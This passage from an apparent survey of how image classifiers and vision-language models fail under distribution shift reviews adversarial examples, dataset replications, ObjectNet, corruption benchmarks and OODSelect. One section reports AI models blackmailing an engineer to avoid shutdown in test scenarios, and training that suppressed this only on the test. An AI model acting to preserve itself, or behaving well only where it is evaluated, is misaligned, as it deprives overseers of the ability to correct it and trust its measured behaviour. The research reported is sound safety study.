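where vₖ and cₖ are fixed for that region. Barring ties, one class has the largest vₖ · x, and its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. The softmax confidence then approaches 1.

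For example, suppose the two logits are 2α + 1 and α + 2. The first is ahead by α − 1:

| α | First logit | Second logit | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 73% |
| 5 | 11 | 7 | 98.2% |
| 10 | 21 | 12 | 99.99% |

The network has learned nothing new about the input between the first row and the last.

Hein and colleagues scaled up random noise until the networks were 99.9% confident. This typically took a factor of only 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because real pixels have a maximum brightness. But when the researchers forced the scaled noise back into the valid range, both networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the noise images.

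Confidence falls somewhat on more natural inputs. The MNIST network's average confidence was 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters and 65% on pictures of clothing. Some detectors of unfamiliar inputs rely on this drop. But a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the digits would also have accepted 37% of the letters.

Training a network to have low confidence in one untested region doesn't necessarily give it low confidence in another. Hein and colleagues also trained networks to have low confidence on noise. This reduced the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value with ten classes, without increasing its test error. But the same network's average confidence was still 76% on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs with different classes.

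### Failures next to tested inputs

An untested region can also be right beside a test image. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network mislabel it. Hein and colleagues made such examples from MNIST test digits by changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard network's average confidence on them was 99.9%, slightly higher than on the original digits.

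*Neural Expansion* (2026) helps explain how a network can classify most images correctly and still make errors on images very close to them. It measures how far one can move from a training image in a given direction before the network's label changes. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose inputs have 3,072 dimensions, typically only 10 to 15 directions had much effect on the latent vector. The label stayed the same over long distances in most directions but changed after a short distance in a few. A random change has little effect because it is spread over all the directions, while an attacker can put the whole change into the sensitive ones. Testing random variations of an image will therefore rarely find the adversarial examples near it.

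A network's resistance to small input changes also depends on the seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measures how often one can prove that no change below a certain size alters the label. On MNIST, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on a second, but on the Mars Frost dataset the correlation between the two sets of scores was as low as 31.1%. Choosing the seed that scores best on one test set is therefore not a reliable way to get a robust network.

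### When networks cope with unfamiliar inputs

Networks often get unfamiliar inputs right. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, trained 50 copies of a network to recognise ten kinds of target in simulated radar images with heavy random noise added. They then looked for unfamiliar images in the classifier's latent space. They counted an image as an outlier if it was farther from its nearest reference image than 99% of the reference images were from theirs. The reference images also had added noise.

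When they tested four copies on simulated images without the noise, 48% to 92% of the images counted as outliers, yet the networks classified 92% to 98% of those outliers correctly. The images were far from the training data only because they were cleaner, and the targets were the same.

On real radar images, being an outlier was a stronger sign of error. Depending on the copy, the networks were right on 52% to 78% of the outliers and 76% to 92% of the other images. Distance in the latent space therefore gave some information about errors, but the networks were still right on many of the images it flagged.

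The noise contributed a lot to this success. Copies of the network correctly classified only 11% to 26% of a validation set of real images without it, compared with 73% to 92% with it. Rainey and colleagues suggest that the noise made the networks less sensitive to backgrounds and individual pixels. They chose the amount of noise using those same real images, so the higher figures may be somewhat inflated.

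This suggests that we can expect correct answers on unfamiliar inputs when they differ from the training inputs in something that varied widely in training while the label stayed the same. Roder and Schweighofer's remedy for Waterbirds works this way. They automatically cut out the training birds and pasted them onto each other's backgrounds, which raised accuracy in the worst group to about 92%, even when the original training set had no birds on the wrong background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, also got above 90% without such birds, by first training an existing image model on birds pasted onto random backgrounds. In both cases, the developers knew that the background was the problem.

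The design of a network can have a similar effect. Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, and it learned to classify them by their position in the picture. The researchers note that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned this shortcut.

Training on a huge and varied collection helps less reliably. Roder and Schweighofer also tested general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Qwen3-VL, a model that takes images and text, had 70.6% accuracy in its worst group, even though they told it to ignore the background. CLIP had 31.5% accuracy in its worst group.

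In the radar experiment, the training images showed targets from 13.5 to 16.5 degrees above the horizon, but one set of real test images showed them from about 30 degrees. On this set, the accuracy of the 50 copies ranged from 10.5% to 95.6%. The set had only 114 images of two kinds of target, but sampling error alone would not produce such a wide range. Of the four copies that Rainey and colleagues examined closely, the most accurate on this set also had the most outliers.

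## How far accuracy falls on new data

The spread among Rainey and colleagues' 50 radar networks shows that one network's score on one small set of new images is weak evidence of how much accuracy usually falls when the data shifts. Researchers got better estimates by running several networks on thousands of new images. Much of this work dates from 2019 and 2020, so its numbers describe the networks of that time, but it still helps separate the reasons why accuracy falls.

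### New images collected by the original recipe

Collecting the same test set twice produces one of the mildest shifts. Recht and colleagues did this in 2019 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For CIFAR-10, they drew about 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the originals came from, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original set. For ImageNet, they searched Flickr for photos from about the same years as the originals. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to pick out the photos that showed each class, and kept 10,000.

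Every network did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by about 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best network on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%. The best one on ImageNet fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error on the new ImageNet set is at most about one point, so chance can't explain the drops there.

The ranking of the networks hardly changed. The best network on the old CIFAR-10 test was also the best on the new one. The best on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, but its accuracy matched the winner's to one decimal place. A developer choosing a network by its old score would have chosen about as well as one using the new score, but would have greatly underestimated its errors on new data.

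Researchers had been tuning networks to these two test sets for almost ten years, which might have inflated the old scores. If so, we would expect the newest networks to have lost the most accuracy on the new images, because they came out of the most tuning. But the more accurate networks, which were mostly the newer ones, tended to lose less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, although they note that tuning could still have inflated every network's old score by the same amount.

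To test this, they used each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. They built three versions of the new ImageNet test set from the same pool of Flickr pictures and removed wrongly labelled images by hand. The original images had an average selection frequency of 71%.

| How they chose ten images per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
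|---|---|---|
| To match the frequencies of the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At random from images with a frequency of at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The images with the highest frequencies | 93% | +2.1 points |

The version that matched the original frequencies became the standard replication and is the source of the 72.2% above. Average accuracy varied by 14 points depending on which correctly labelled pictures from one website the test used. The gap between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study was about the same size, excluding AlexNet (from 2012) and a few networks designed to match it.

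### How much of the ImageNet loss remained

Accuracy fell by almost 12 points even though the researchers had matched the selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

About ten workers looked at each image, so each measured frequency was only a rough estimate. Suppose seven out of ten workers pick an image. If it comes from the Flickr pool, where many candidates show the class badly or not at all, 70% is probably an overestimate. If it comes from ImageNet, whose makers had already removed most of the poor images, 70% is more likely to be an underestimate. Matching a Flickr image to an ImageNet image because both scored 70% therefore tends to put a less recognisable picture into the new test set.

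Engstrom and colleagues work this out in a simple model. With n workers per image, the new test set is a mixture in which the share of images that follow ImageNet's true frequencies is

n / (n + α + β).

The numbers α and β describe how the true frequencies are spread. If both are 2 and there are ten workers, 71% of the new set would be like ImageNet and 29% like the Flickr pool. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share would rise to 91%, but no finite number of workers would bring it to 100%.

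The researchers then mixed the old and new images together and showed each one to 40 workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the new ones had been two points higher in the first measurement. Reweighting the new images to match the selection frequencies of the originals cut the average accuracy loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. When the researchers also modelled the noise that remains even with 40 workers, the loss was 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. With a different statistical correction, it was 4.6 points.

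When Engstrom and colleagues repeated the matching with five of the original votes per image instead of ten, the loss grew from 12 points to 14, as we would expect if noisy votes were the cause. Some of the remaining 3.6 points may also be noise, because the model doesn't account for some workers picking far more images than others. After the correction, the relationship between old and new accuracy across networks was still close to a straight line.

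The replication was not a faithful copy of ImageNet's test set, and about 70% of the drop in accuracy came from images that people found harder to recognise. But the best networks still mislabelled 28% of the new images, whose labels Recht and colleagues had checked. ImageNet's test set has relatively few pictures that people find somewhat hard to recognise, and networks do much worse on those pictures. Recht and colleagues add that they could have built an even harder test set from correctly labelled Flickr images that more than half of the workers picked.

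### Unusual viewpoints and backgrounds

People choose what to show in the photographs they upload, so chairs usually appear upright in rooms where chairs belong. To avoid this bias, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid people to photograph objects in their own homes for *ObjectNet*. A phone app randomly assigned each person one of four rooms, one of 50 ways to turn the object and one of three camera angles. The researchers received 95,824 pictures and kept 50,000, which show 313 kinds of object.

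Four rooms, 50 rotations and three angles make 600 combinations for most kinds of object, and up to 187,800 across all 313 kinds. Even this test set can cover only about a quarter of them, but random assignment keeps the usual combinations from dominating it.

Barbu and colleagues tested six ImageNet-trained networks, published between 2012 and 2018, on the 113 kinds of object that ImageNet and ObjectNet share. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both test sets, but the gap stayed large. Most objects in the ObjectNet pictures were near the centre with little in front of them, so the pictures were not hard in every way.

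Borji (2020) objected in *ObjectNet Dataset* that many ObjectNet pictures show several objects, while ImageNet pictures often show one object close up. A network that correctly names the table under a banana would get no credit when the label is "banana". Borji drew a box around the labeled object in each of the 18,574 relevant images and ran six networks on only the boxed areas. For one network, accuracy on bananas rose from about 27% to 70%. Overall, the networks scored 20 to 30 points higher on the boxed areas than on the whole images. Their scores on the boxed areas were only 10 to 15 points above those Barbu and colleagues published, because Borji's code gave lower scores on whole images than theirs.

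Borji estimates that a gap of at least 15 points would remain even if boxes added 30 points to the published scores. I would not attribute the remaining gap to unusual viewpoints and backgrounds alone.

The box gives the network the object's location, which a deployed classifier would not have. The ImageNet scores in the comparison were for whole images, and cropping might improve those too. Borji also found some wrong labels and some objects that people would struggle to recognise.

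### Synthetic corruptions

When a new test set uses different photographs from the old one, it is hard to tell whether accuracy fell because the pictures are unfamiliar or because they are harder. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) avoided this problem by altering the ImageNet validation images. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, fog, snow and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stay the same, so any drop in accuracy must come from the corruption.

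Some corruptions are harder than others, so the researchers compare each network with AlexNet. For corruption c, they add up the network's error rates E over the five severities s and divide by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^AlexNet_{s,c}.

The mean corruption error is a ratio of errors averaged over the 15 corruptions, so a value of 76.7% does not mean that the network mislabels 76.7% of the images.

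ResNet-50's advantage over AlexNet shrinks a lot on corrupted images. On clean images, ResNet-50 gets 23.9% wrong and AlexNet 43.5%, so ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors. Its mean corruption error is 76.7%, which means it makes 76.7% as many errors as AlexNet on corrupted images, averaged over the types of corruption. The figure is 57% when the brightness changes, but 89% when the image looks as if it were behind frosted glass. Hendrycks and Dietterich also measured how much error the corruptions add to each network's clean error, and found almost no improvement from AlexNet to ResNet.

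D'Amour and colleagues found that heavy pixelation lowered the accuracy of their copies of ResNet-50 by about 56 percentage points. Pixelation is one of the 15 corruptions, but the average drop over all severities would be smaller because this was a severe case.

ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, much as a coverage score does, so its average doesn't predict how well a network will do on images from any particular camera. Training on a few corruptions also may not protect a network against the rest. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types.

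### New hospitals, cameras and regions

Outside the laboratory, data differs from the training set in several ways at once. Koh and colleagues assembled the WILDS datasets to test networks under these conditions by holding back whole sources of data from training. In Camelyon17, a network looks for tumours in images of tissue from a hospital that supplied no training images. In iWildCam, it identifies animals in pictures from automatic cameras at new locations. In FMoW, it classifies buildings and land use in satellite images from later years, and researchers compare its accuracy between regions of the world.

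*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists 85,054 test images for Camelyon17 and 42,791 for iWildCam, so sampling individual images adds little uncertainty. But all the Camelyon17 test images come from one hospital, so they give a sample of only one hospital for estimating how the network would do at hospitals in general.

A drop in accuracy at a new hospital can also have two causes. The hospital's images may be unfamiliar to the network, or they may be harder for any network. Training a second network on images from that hospital can help show which is the case. If the second network does well on other images from the same hospital, the first network's errors are probably due to unfamiliarity.

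Researchers have designed many training methods to reduce such drops in accuracy. Yu and colleagues conclude from earlier comparisons that none has improved substantially on ordinary training. The developers of methods with large gains on Waterbirds knew which feature would mislead the network, so those gains don't necessarily contradict this conclusion. At a new hospital, the misleading feature could be the stain, the scanner or something nobody has thought of.

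### Models trained on data from the web

Training on enough pictures might prevent these drops in accuracy. ImageNet may contain few chairs lying on their sides, but the web has plenty, so ObjectNet may contain little that is new to a model trained on web pictures.

This makes high scores on the older test sets hard to interpret. The model may handle unfamiliar conditions well, or it may have been trained on similar pictures or on the test images themselves. Whether the model generalised or had seen similar pictures doesn't matter to someone whose own pictures resemble ObjectNet's, but it matters a great deal to someone who expects conditions that are rare on the web.

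Barbu and colleagues put a red border one pixel wide around each ObjectNet image so that anyone can search for copies in other collections. They point out that researchers had already found an overlap between ImageNet and a popular set of bird photographs. Outsiders can't make such checks for many of the best-known models because the developers don't release the training data.

There is evidence that web-scale training leaves some weaknesses in place, such as the errors CLIP and Qwen3-VL make on Waterbirds. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked more broadly for weaknesses in vision-language models, which take both images and text.

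Lin and colleagues couldn't search for pictures missing from secret training data, so they looked for objects that were only weakly connected to the rest of the picture or looked unusual. They started from photographs of everyday scenes and streets in which people had already labelled the objects. They used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that can match images with text, to score how well each label fitted its picture. A model flagged a label if the label scored below a threshold or a different label scored higher. The benchmark has about 40,000 items, of which 22,000 were flagged by only one model and 18,000 by both.

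The models had to answer whether the picture contained the object, and also whether it did not contain it. Always answering yes would therefore score 50%. These are the accuracies of five of the ten models:

| Model | Unflagged items | Flagged by one scorer | Flagged by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.7% | 68.7% | 66.3% |
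| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.4% | 64.7% | 68.7% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.7% | 72.4% | 58.5% |

All ten models lost between 21 and 34 points on the items that both scorers flagged. Asking the models to reason step by step raised Gemini's accuracy on these items from 63.5% to 73.5%, but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on the unflagged items from 92.0% to 78.1%.

Some of the loss comes from how Lin and colleagues chose the items. They picked labels that were difficult for CLIP and BLIP-2, and the same labels are likely to be difficult for similar models. One of the ten tested models, LLaVA-NeXT, uses CLIP to process its images. Using other models to select the labels changed the accuracy of four tested models by only about two points, but those other models had also learned by matching images with text. The researchers tried using one to four models for the selection and chose two, the number at which most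 of the tested models did worst.

OODBench does offer evidence that such items are rare in training. It estimates that matching pairs of images and labels overlapped with the training data by less than 5% for 49 of 50 open models. This makes it good evidence that web-trained models had weak regions within ordinary photographs, but much weaker evidence of how often users would run into them. The models are also mostly from 2024 and well behind the best of late 2026, so their scores don't indicate how current models would score.

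### When the test measures behaviour

The same problem arises when developers test how a model behaves. In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, reported that models from several developers sometimes did serious harm in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to train this behaviour out of Claude.

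They attribute it largely to a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's training against harmful behaviour used conversations without tools. In the test scenarios, the model could use tools such as email and act without asking anyone.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the assistant always declined to do harm. The share of test runs in which the model chose the harmful action fell only from 22% to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the example answers also discussed the model's values and ethics, and to about 1% with almost three times as much of this data.

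The training nearly eliminated misbehaviour on the test but did not reduce it in separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone there, but it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

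Training on quite different material generalized better. In one dataset, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the model itself never faces the dilemma. Training on this dataset matched the best result on the test with 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on an older version of the audits. The quality of the answers was crucial. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

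In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The model improved faster on the test even when the only change was to add descriptions of tools it never needed to ordinary training conversations.

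Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, while Opus 4 blackmailed in up to 96% of runs. A perfect score is weak evidence about other situations when a model has trained on scenarios similar to the test. The audits are better evidence, but they also cover a finite list of failures. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models.

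### The measured losses in accuracy

The image tests below used different networks and different ways of choosing images, so the table doesn't rank the kinds of shift by severity.

| Data set | Kind of shift | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 replication, best network | New images, same recipe | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2019 |
| ImageNet replication, best network | New images, same recipe, but harder to recognise | 82.9% | 72.2% | 2019 |
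| ImageNet replication, average after Engstrom and colleagues' correction | New images, equally recognisable | Varies by network | 3.6 points lower | 2020 |
| ObjectNet, six networks | Random viewpoints, rotations and backgrounds | Varies by network | 40 to 45 points lower | 2019 |
| Pixelated ImageNet, average of 50 copies of ResNet-50 | Severe synthetic corruption | 75.9% | 19.7% | 2020 |
| OODBench, GPT-4o | Objects that two other models found hard to match | 92.0% | 65.1% | 2026 |

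## When a higher test score predicts better accuracy elsewhere

Every network lost accuracy on Recht and colleagues' new test images, but the ranking of the networks hardly changed. If most distribution shifts preserve the ranking like this, developers can choose between networks by their ordinary test scores.

### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues checked how general the pattern is. They trained more than 3,000 models and plotted each one's accuracy on an OOD test set against its accuracy on an in-distribution one. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay close to a rising straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for.

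| Training data | OOD test data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A newly collected version | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same classes, with pictures from ImageNet | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with synthetic fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | Recht and colleagues' replication | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | Later years, accuracy in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
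| iWildCam, after pretraining on ImageNet | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam only | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

The models ranged from nearest-neighbour methods, which label an image by the most similar training images, to large neural networks. On CIFAR-10, models stayed on the same line when their size, training time or number of training images changed. The satellite result is especially encouraging because the researchers measured accuracy only in the worst region, and the ordinary test score still predicted which models would do better there.

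The line helps with choosing a model, but as Baek, Jiang and colleagues point out, it doesn't give the model's OOD accuracy without labelled OOD data.

### Why the ranking can hold while accuracy falls

The lines are straighter when both accuracies are on the probit scale. The probit of an accuracy a is

Φ⁻¹(a),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1, and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The scale stretches differences near 100%, so going from 98% to 99% counts for about 11 times as much as going from 50% to 51%.

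Suppose a shift multiplies every model's probit by 0.7:

| Accuracy on the old test | Probit | New probit | Accuracy on the new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84.1% | 1 | 0.7 | 75.8% |
| 97.7% | 2 | 1.4 | 91.9% |
| 99.87% | 3 | 2.1 | 98.2% |

All three models become less accurate but keep the same ranking. The most accurate one loses the fewest percentage points, as in Recht and colleagues' replications. But the middle model's error rate more than triples, from 2.3% to 8.1%.

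Miller and colleagues show how a shift could have this effect in a simple case with two classes. The inputs of each class form a round cloud with standard deviation σ in d-dimensional space, one centred at μ and the other at −μ. A linear classifier labels each input according to which side of a flat boundary through the origin it falls on. If u is the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary, the classifier's accuracy is Φ(u·μ/σ), so the probit of that accuracy is u·μ/σ.

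Now let the shift change the centre to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation to γσ. The new probit is

(α/γ) × (old probit) + β(u·Δ)/(γσ).

The factor α/γ is the same for every classifier, so the first term preserves the ranking. The second term differs between classifiers and could change the ranking, but u·Δ is typically only about 1/√d, which is 0.003 in 100,000 dimensions.

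This argument holds only if the direction of the shift is unrelated to the directions the classifiers use. If many classifiers rely on the same shortcut and the shift reverses it, the second term can be large. Miller and colleagues make a similar point about an adversary who chooses the shift after seeing the models.

The theory also predicts that the linear relationship should weaken when a shift changes how pixels vary together. The researchers tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 when the noise in each pixel was independent, and 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original photographs. These results matched the prediction, even though photographs don't form the round clouds that the theory assumes.

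### Where the line breaks

Miller and colleagues found no clear linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection task that tests models on images from a new hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. It may be partly because many of the images come from the same slides. When the researchers filled a CIFAR-10 test set with altered copies of a few pictures, out-of-distribution accuracy also became more variable.

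On the same task, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that networks with higher test accuracy can be less accurate elsewhere. They retrained only the last layer of ten trained networks, using ten random seeds for each network and one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all ten networks, the versions that did better at the familiar hospitals tended to do worse at the new one.

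These versions differed little in test accuracy, so the researchers widened the range by training 24 last layers at a time and penalising them for relying on the same features. In the clearest plots, accuracy at the new hospital rose with test accuracy up to a point and then fell. When the researchers combined all ten networks in one plot and kept only the last layers trained for ten passes, the downward trends disappeared. Earlier studies may have missed inverse relationships for this reason.

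Teney and colleagues also found inverse relationships on four of five other datasets when they used ordinary training methods. These included Waterbirds and a task of sorting scientific abstracts by subject, where the test abstracts came from a different period. The results with ordinary training matter because a sceptic could say that nobody would deploy models trained to differ from each other.

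They attribute this to features that can help on one distribution and mislead on another. They suggest that mild shifts produce a rising line, larger shifts produce a falling line or no clear trend, and the most severe shifts produce low accuracy for every model, though they call this ordering informal. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (*Accuracy on the wrong line*, 2024) add that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the relationship negative.

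Nobody knows how common inverse relationships are, and Teney and colleagues say their frequency is hard to estimate. The trade-off can be avoided, since methods that use extra knowledge about Camelyon17 beat all of Teney and colleagues' models on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution data. But a developer who keeps only the models with the highest test scores won't find out whether a slightly lower-scoring model does better on other data.

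### Whether benchmarks contain the shifts that matter

On most benchmarks, models that score higher on the in-distribution test set also tend to be more accurate on data from other distributions. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that these benchmarks don't test for harmful shortcuts, so the pattern doesn't show that such shortcuts are rare.

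Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a network that tells cows from camels by whether the background is grass or sand. New pictures expose this shortcut only if they weaken or reverse the link between animal and background. An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives this as a condition for a reliable benchmark. It reports that benchmarks with such a reversal don't show a strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original test set and accuracy on the new data.

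Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a distribution shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and prove that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. They find that most leading OOD datasets still show accuracy on the line. They recommend building new benchmarks from events that change the data naturally, such as a pandemic.

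The absence of reversed shortcuts from these benchmarks is a good reason not to treat a high score on them as proof that a network avoids shortcuts, but it doesn't show how often deployment data reverse a shortcut. WILDS took its shifts from real applications, so the linear trend in accuracy on its satellite images is evidence that the ordinary test score can be a good guide in practice. If a developer's data will change in the way those images did, the lack of a reversed shortcut in the benchmark is not a problem.

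### OODSelect

A rising line for a whole dataset can also hide a falling one for part of it. Suppose model A scores 90% on the ordinary test and model B scores 95%. At a new hospital, a shortcut still works for 80% of the images but misleads on the other 20%:

| Model | Where the shortcut works | Where it misleads | All new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 60% | 80.0% |
| B | 93% | 40% | 82.4% |

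B is better overall, as its test score predicts, but much worse on a fifth of the images.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, introduced a method called OODSelect to look for such images without knowing what the shortcut is:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of models on the same in-distribution data, varying their design, starting weights and training settings. Measure each model's accuracy on an in-distribution test set.
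2. Run every model on every labelled OOD image. Record a 1 if the model is right and a 0 if it is wrong, which gives a table with one row per model and one column per image.
3. Choose a number of images, S, and search for the S images on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on the chosen images again, using models that played no part in the search.

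The correlation in step 3 is Pearson's, which is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one. There are far too many possible subsets to try them all. OODSelect instead gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and gradually adjusts the weights to minimise

corr(a, b(s)) + λ(S − Σsⱼ)².

Here, a contains the models' in-distribution accuracies and b(s) contains their accuracies on the weighted images, both on the probit scale. The second term, with strength λ, pushes the total weight towards S.

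One of the datasets, Terra Incognita, consists of pictures of wild animals from automatic cameras. The models were trained on pictures from three locations and tested on pictures from a fourth. Across all 6,122 new pictures, the correlation was 0.89, but on a subset of 1,000, about 16%, it was −0.77. The researchers' examples from this subset include partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while their examples from outside it include bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight.

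For chest X-rays, the models were trained on four collections to detect whether an image shows any abnormality, and the OOD images came from a fifth. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. The paper's detailed results instead give −0.46 for a subset of that size, but both figures are negative, as is the −0.83 given for a subset of 50,000.

PACS contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, and the sketches served as the OOD data. The correlation across all 3,929 sketches was 0.81, and OODSelect lowered it to −0.30 only on a subset of 250.

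### How much an optimised subset proves

Anyone who searches 71,433 images for those that the better models got wrong will find some, so the researchers searched with 60% of the models, used another 20% to choose settings and reported results for the remaining 20%, which is about 360 models for the chest X-rays. If weaker models had got the chosen images right by luck, new models would not repeat the pattern. If models differed only in general skill, the better ones would be at least as likely to get any given image right. A clearly negative correlation among many new models is therefore good evidence that better models do worse on those images.

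The new models could still share a quirk with the ones used in the search, because the random split puts closely related models in both groups. When the researchers also tried keeping each family of designs in a single group, the strength of the correlation changed but their conclusion did not. However, the example they show is the chest X-rays, where the effect is strongest.

The paper also reports rank correlations, which compare only the order of the models, so a few extreme models affect them less. The last two columns are controls, subsets of the same size that the researchers chose either at random or by taking the images that the most models got wrong.

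| Dataset | Images in subset | OODSelect, Pearson | OODSelect, rank | Random, Pearson | Most misclassified, Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 30,000 (42%) | −0.99 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| Chest X-rays | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Online comments, toxic or not | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Terra Incognita | 1,000 (16%) | −0.77 | −0.22 | 0.89 | −0.24 |
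| Camelyon17, one hospital | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| PACS | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |

The results for chest X-rays and online comments hold on both measures. The Terra Incognita result is much weaker by rank, although a subset of 1,500 pictures has a rank correlation of −0.54. The rank correlation is positive for PACS and this Camelyon17 hospital, so I wouldn't count either as a clear case of higher test scores going with lower accuracy elsewhere.

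The random subsets show that using fewer images doesn't cause the negative correlations, but they can't be used to estimate how low a search could push the correlation in data without shortcuts. The held-out models address that question better.

The most-misclassified subsets are a control for the possibility that OODSelect just picks hard or wrongly labelled images. For subsets of up to 1,000 chest X-rays, the control's correlation is exactly 0.00, probably because every model gets every image wrong, so their accuracies don't differ. The control is more informative at 30,000 images, where its correlation is 0.26 and OODSelect's is −0.99.

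Neither control rules out wrong labels that only the better models contradict. If an X-ray shows a disease but is labelled normal, a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Different labelling rules would have a similar effect, and the chest X-ray collections followed different guidelines. A model that learned the first collections' rules more precisely could disagree more with the fifth collection's labels without using any shortcut.

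Some evidence counts against simple labelling mistakes as the explanation. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that they had not trained on these tasks. The models that were more accurate on the in-distribution images also tended to be more accurate on the OODSelect images, with a correlation of 0.94 for the chest X-rays. If most of the OODSelect labels were wrong, we would expect better vision-language models to do worse on those images too. This doesn't rule out different labelling rules, because these models had not learned the first collections' rules. The researchers also warn against concluding that vision-language models are immune to shortcuts, since the models may have been trained on these public datasets.

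The chosen subset had nearly the same share of normal chest X-rays as the full set (39% compared with 38%), so the search also doesn't seem to have relied on changing that share. A subset made up mostly of healthy or mostly of sick patients could have reversed the ranking, because a model that labels X-rays normal more readily does better on healthy patients and worse on sick ones.

What the chosen images have in common is less clear. In the chest X-ray subset, 68% of images showed one type of pleural condition, which affects the lining around the lungs, compared with 61% overall. The subset also differed in patients' sex and race and in the presence of medical devices. For the collections of everyday pictures, the researchers asked AI models to describe the subsets, but did not find answers such as "extreme weather conditions" reliable. Choosing the images farthest from the training data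 in CLIP's latent space did not reproduce the negative correlations, so the chosen images are not simply the most unfamiliar ones.

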